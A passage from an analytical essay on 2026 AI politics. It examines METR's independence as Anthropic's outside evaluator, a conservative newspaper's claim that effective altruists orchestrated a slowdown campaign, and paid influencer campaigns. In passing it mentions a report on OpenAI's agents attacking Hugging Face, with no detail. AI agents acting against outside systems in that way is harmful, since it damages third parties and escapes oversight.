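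Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this honesty but still answers no. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The Blaze cites some of the same ties but warns about METR's "globalist roots", a claim readers can't check. Gyges's argument supports stricter inspection of AI companies, perhaps by a government, which few of the people attacking METR in September wanted.

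Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, with company hardware and desks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Conflicts of interest matter here because nobody outside can repeat their work, so outsiders have to take METR's word if the six report that all is well. METR staff's friendships matter much less when METR publishes a measurement that other researchers can repeat. They have even less to do with whether advanced AI is dangerous, which people can judge from public evidence without trusting METR.

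Anthropic has taken some precautions. It can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. It has also brought in the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has no obvious tie to effective altruism, but it sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has its own conflict of interest.

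In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding appears to come from METR. If so, METR was willing to publish something embarrassing to Anthropic, though the finding also fits Amodei's argument that AI is moving too fast. Reporting that a profitable model was unsafe to sell would be a much harder test of that willingness.

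### Did effective altruists plan the slowdown campaign?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, argued that effective altruists had used the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. It documented many links between the people involved but had to infer that they were following a plan.

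| What the Review documents | What it infers |
|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter and have leaders or funders with EA ties | The movement orchestrated the letter |
| Authors of the METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face had worked for EA groups | The report prepared the way for the slowdown campaign |
| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July had accepted donations from Anthropic | The bills were part of the effort |
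| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and Encode's general counsel soon shared the post | The movement planned the media coverage |

The last row contains the best evidence. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. He had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and he may have told friends what was coming. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and a reader could have looked for his account after seeing the interview. Even if Encode helped him, that would show only that people had planned one announcement, not that they had also arranged the letter, the bills, the METR report and Amodei's essay.

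Some of the other links are weaker than they look. Page Hedley of Guidelight became a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024. The FTX fund that had given Longview $17.9 million had collapsed over a year earlier. His colleague Steven Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. The Review also reports that Redwood's founder once dated a former FTX executive. It says the letter asked the government to slow AI development, when the signatories had instead asked for the tools to do so.

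The Review would have found ties like these whether or not there was a plan, because effective altruism paid for so much of the field. Suppose four in five organisations working on catastrophic AI risk have a tie to the movement. If four organisations respond to the same event without consulting one another, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least three have such a tie. To show that there was a plan, the Review would need messages between the people involved, or a grant for this campaign.

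Readers should still know about some of these ties. Ajeya Cotra co-wrote the report on what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. She is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation a few weeks after the report came out. There is no evidence that this affected the report, but a reader could fairly ask when his talks with OpenAI began. The Review mentions the marriage only as another link to effective altruism.

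The Review's method can also connect the Review to almost anyone. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student and later co-founded Palantir, whose technology chief has attacked the AI safety movement. Thiel was also an early donor to MIRI. The newspaper is therefore linked to both sides through Thiel, and neither link shows whether its article is right. The Review concedes that the campaign's recommendations might reduce existential risk, but then suggests that safety could be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what those are.

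### Investors and influencers

Safety advocates often dismiss their opponents in the same way. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies. Those interests matter when an official or adviser shapes rules in private, because outsiders can't see whether he is protecting his own money. But they don't make the argument about China any weaker.

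The AI industry also spends heavily on politics. Its super PAC, Leading the Future, had about $100 million and chose Alex Bores as its first target, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had written an AI safety bill. He said the group's backers sounded "terrified".

Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the same super PAC, paid for a social media campaign in 2026. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a Wired investigation described in The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. One suggested script had the influencer say they had "just found out" that China was trying to overtake America. An earlier post in the campaign was labelled as an advertisement, with no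 mention of who had paid for it. Leading the Future says that executives from OpenAI, Palantir and other companies support it, but OpenAI and Palantir denied that the companies themselves had funded the campaign.

Viewers deserved to know that the influencer was paid, just as conservatives deserved to know who had started Humans First. But China may be catching up even though an influencer was paid to say so. A safety advocate who exposes the payment still has to explain how America could slow down without losing its lead.

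A subtler example is a Mother Jones article that explains the administration's enthusiasm for AI as a display of masculine dominance. It also quotes Fred Turner, a Stanford communication professor, who thinks it natural to assume that Trump sees a chance to profit from data centres. Both explanations may be partly true, but the article doesn't say whether a slowdown would help China. Turner also told the magazine that he would like to teach the world to separate policy debates from "questions of sexual style and ethics".
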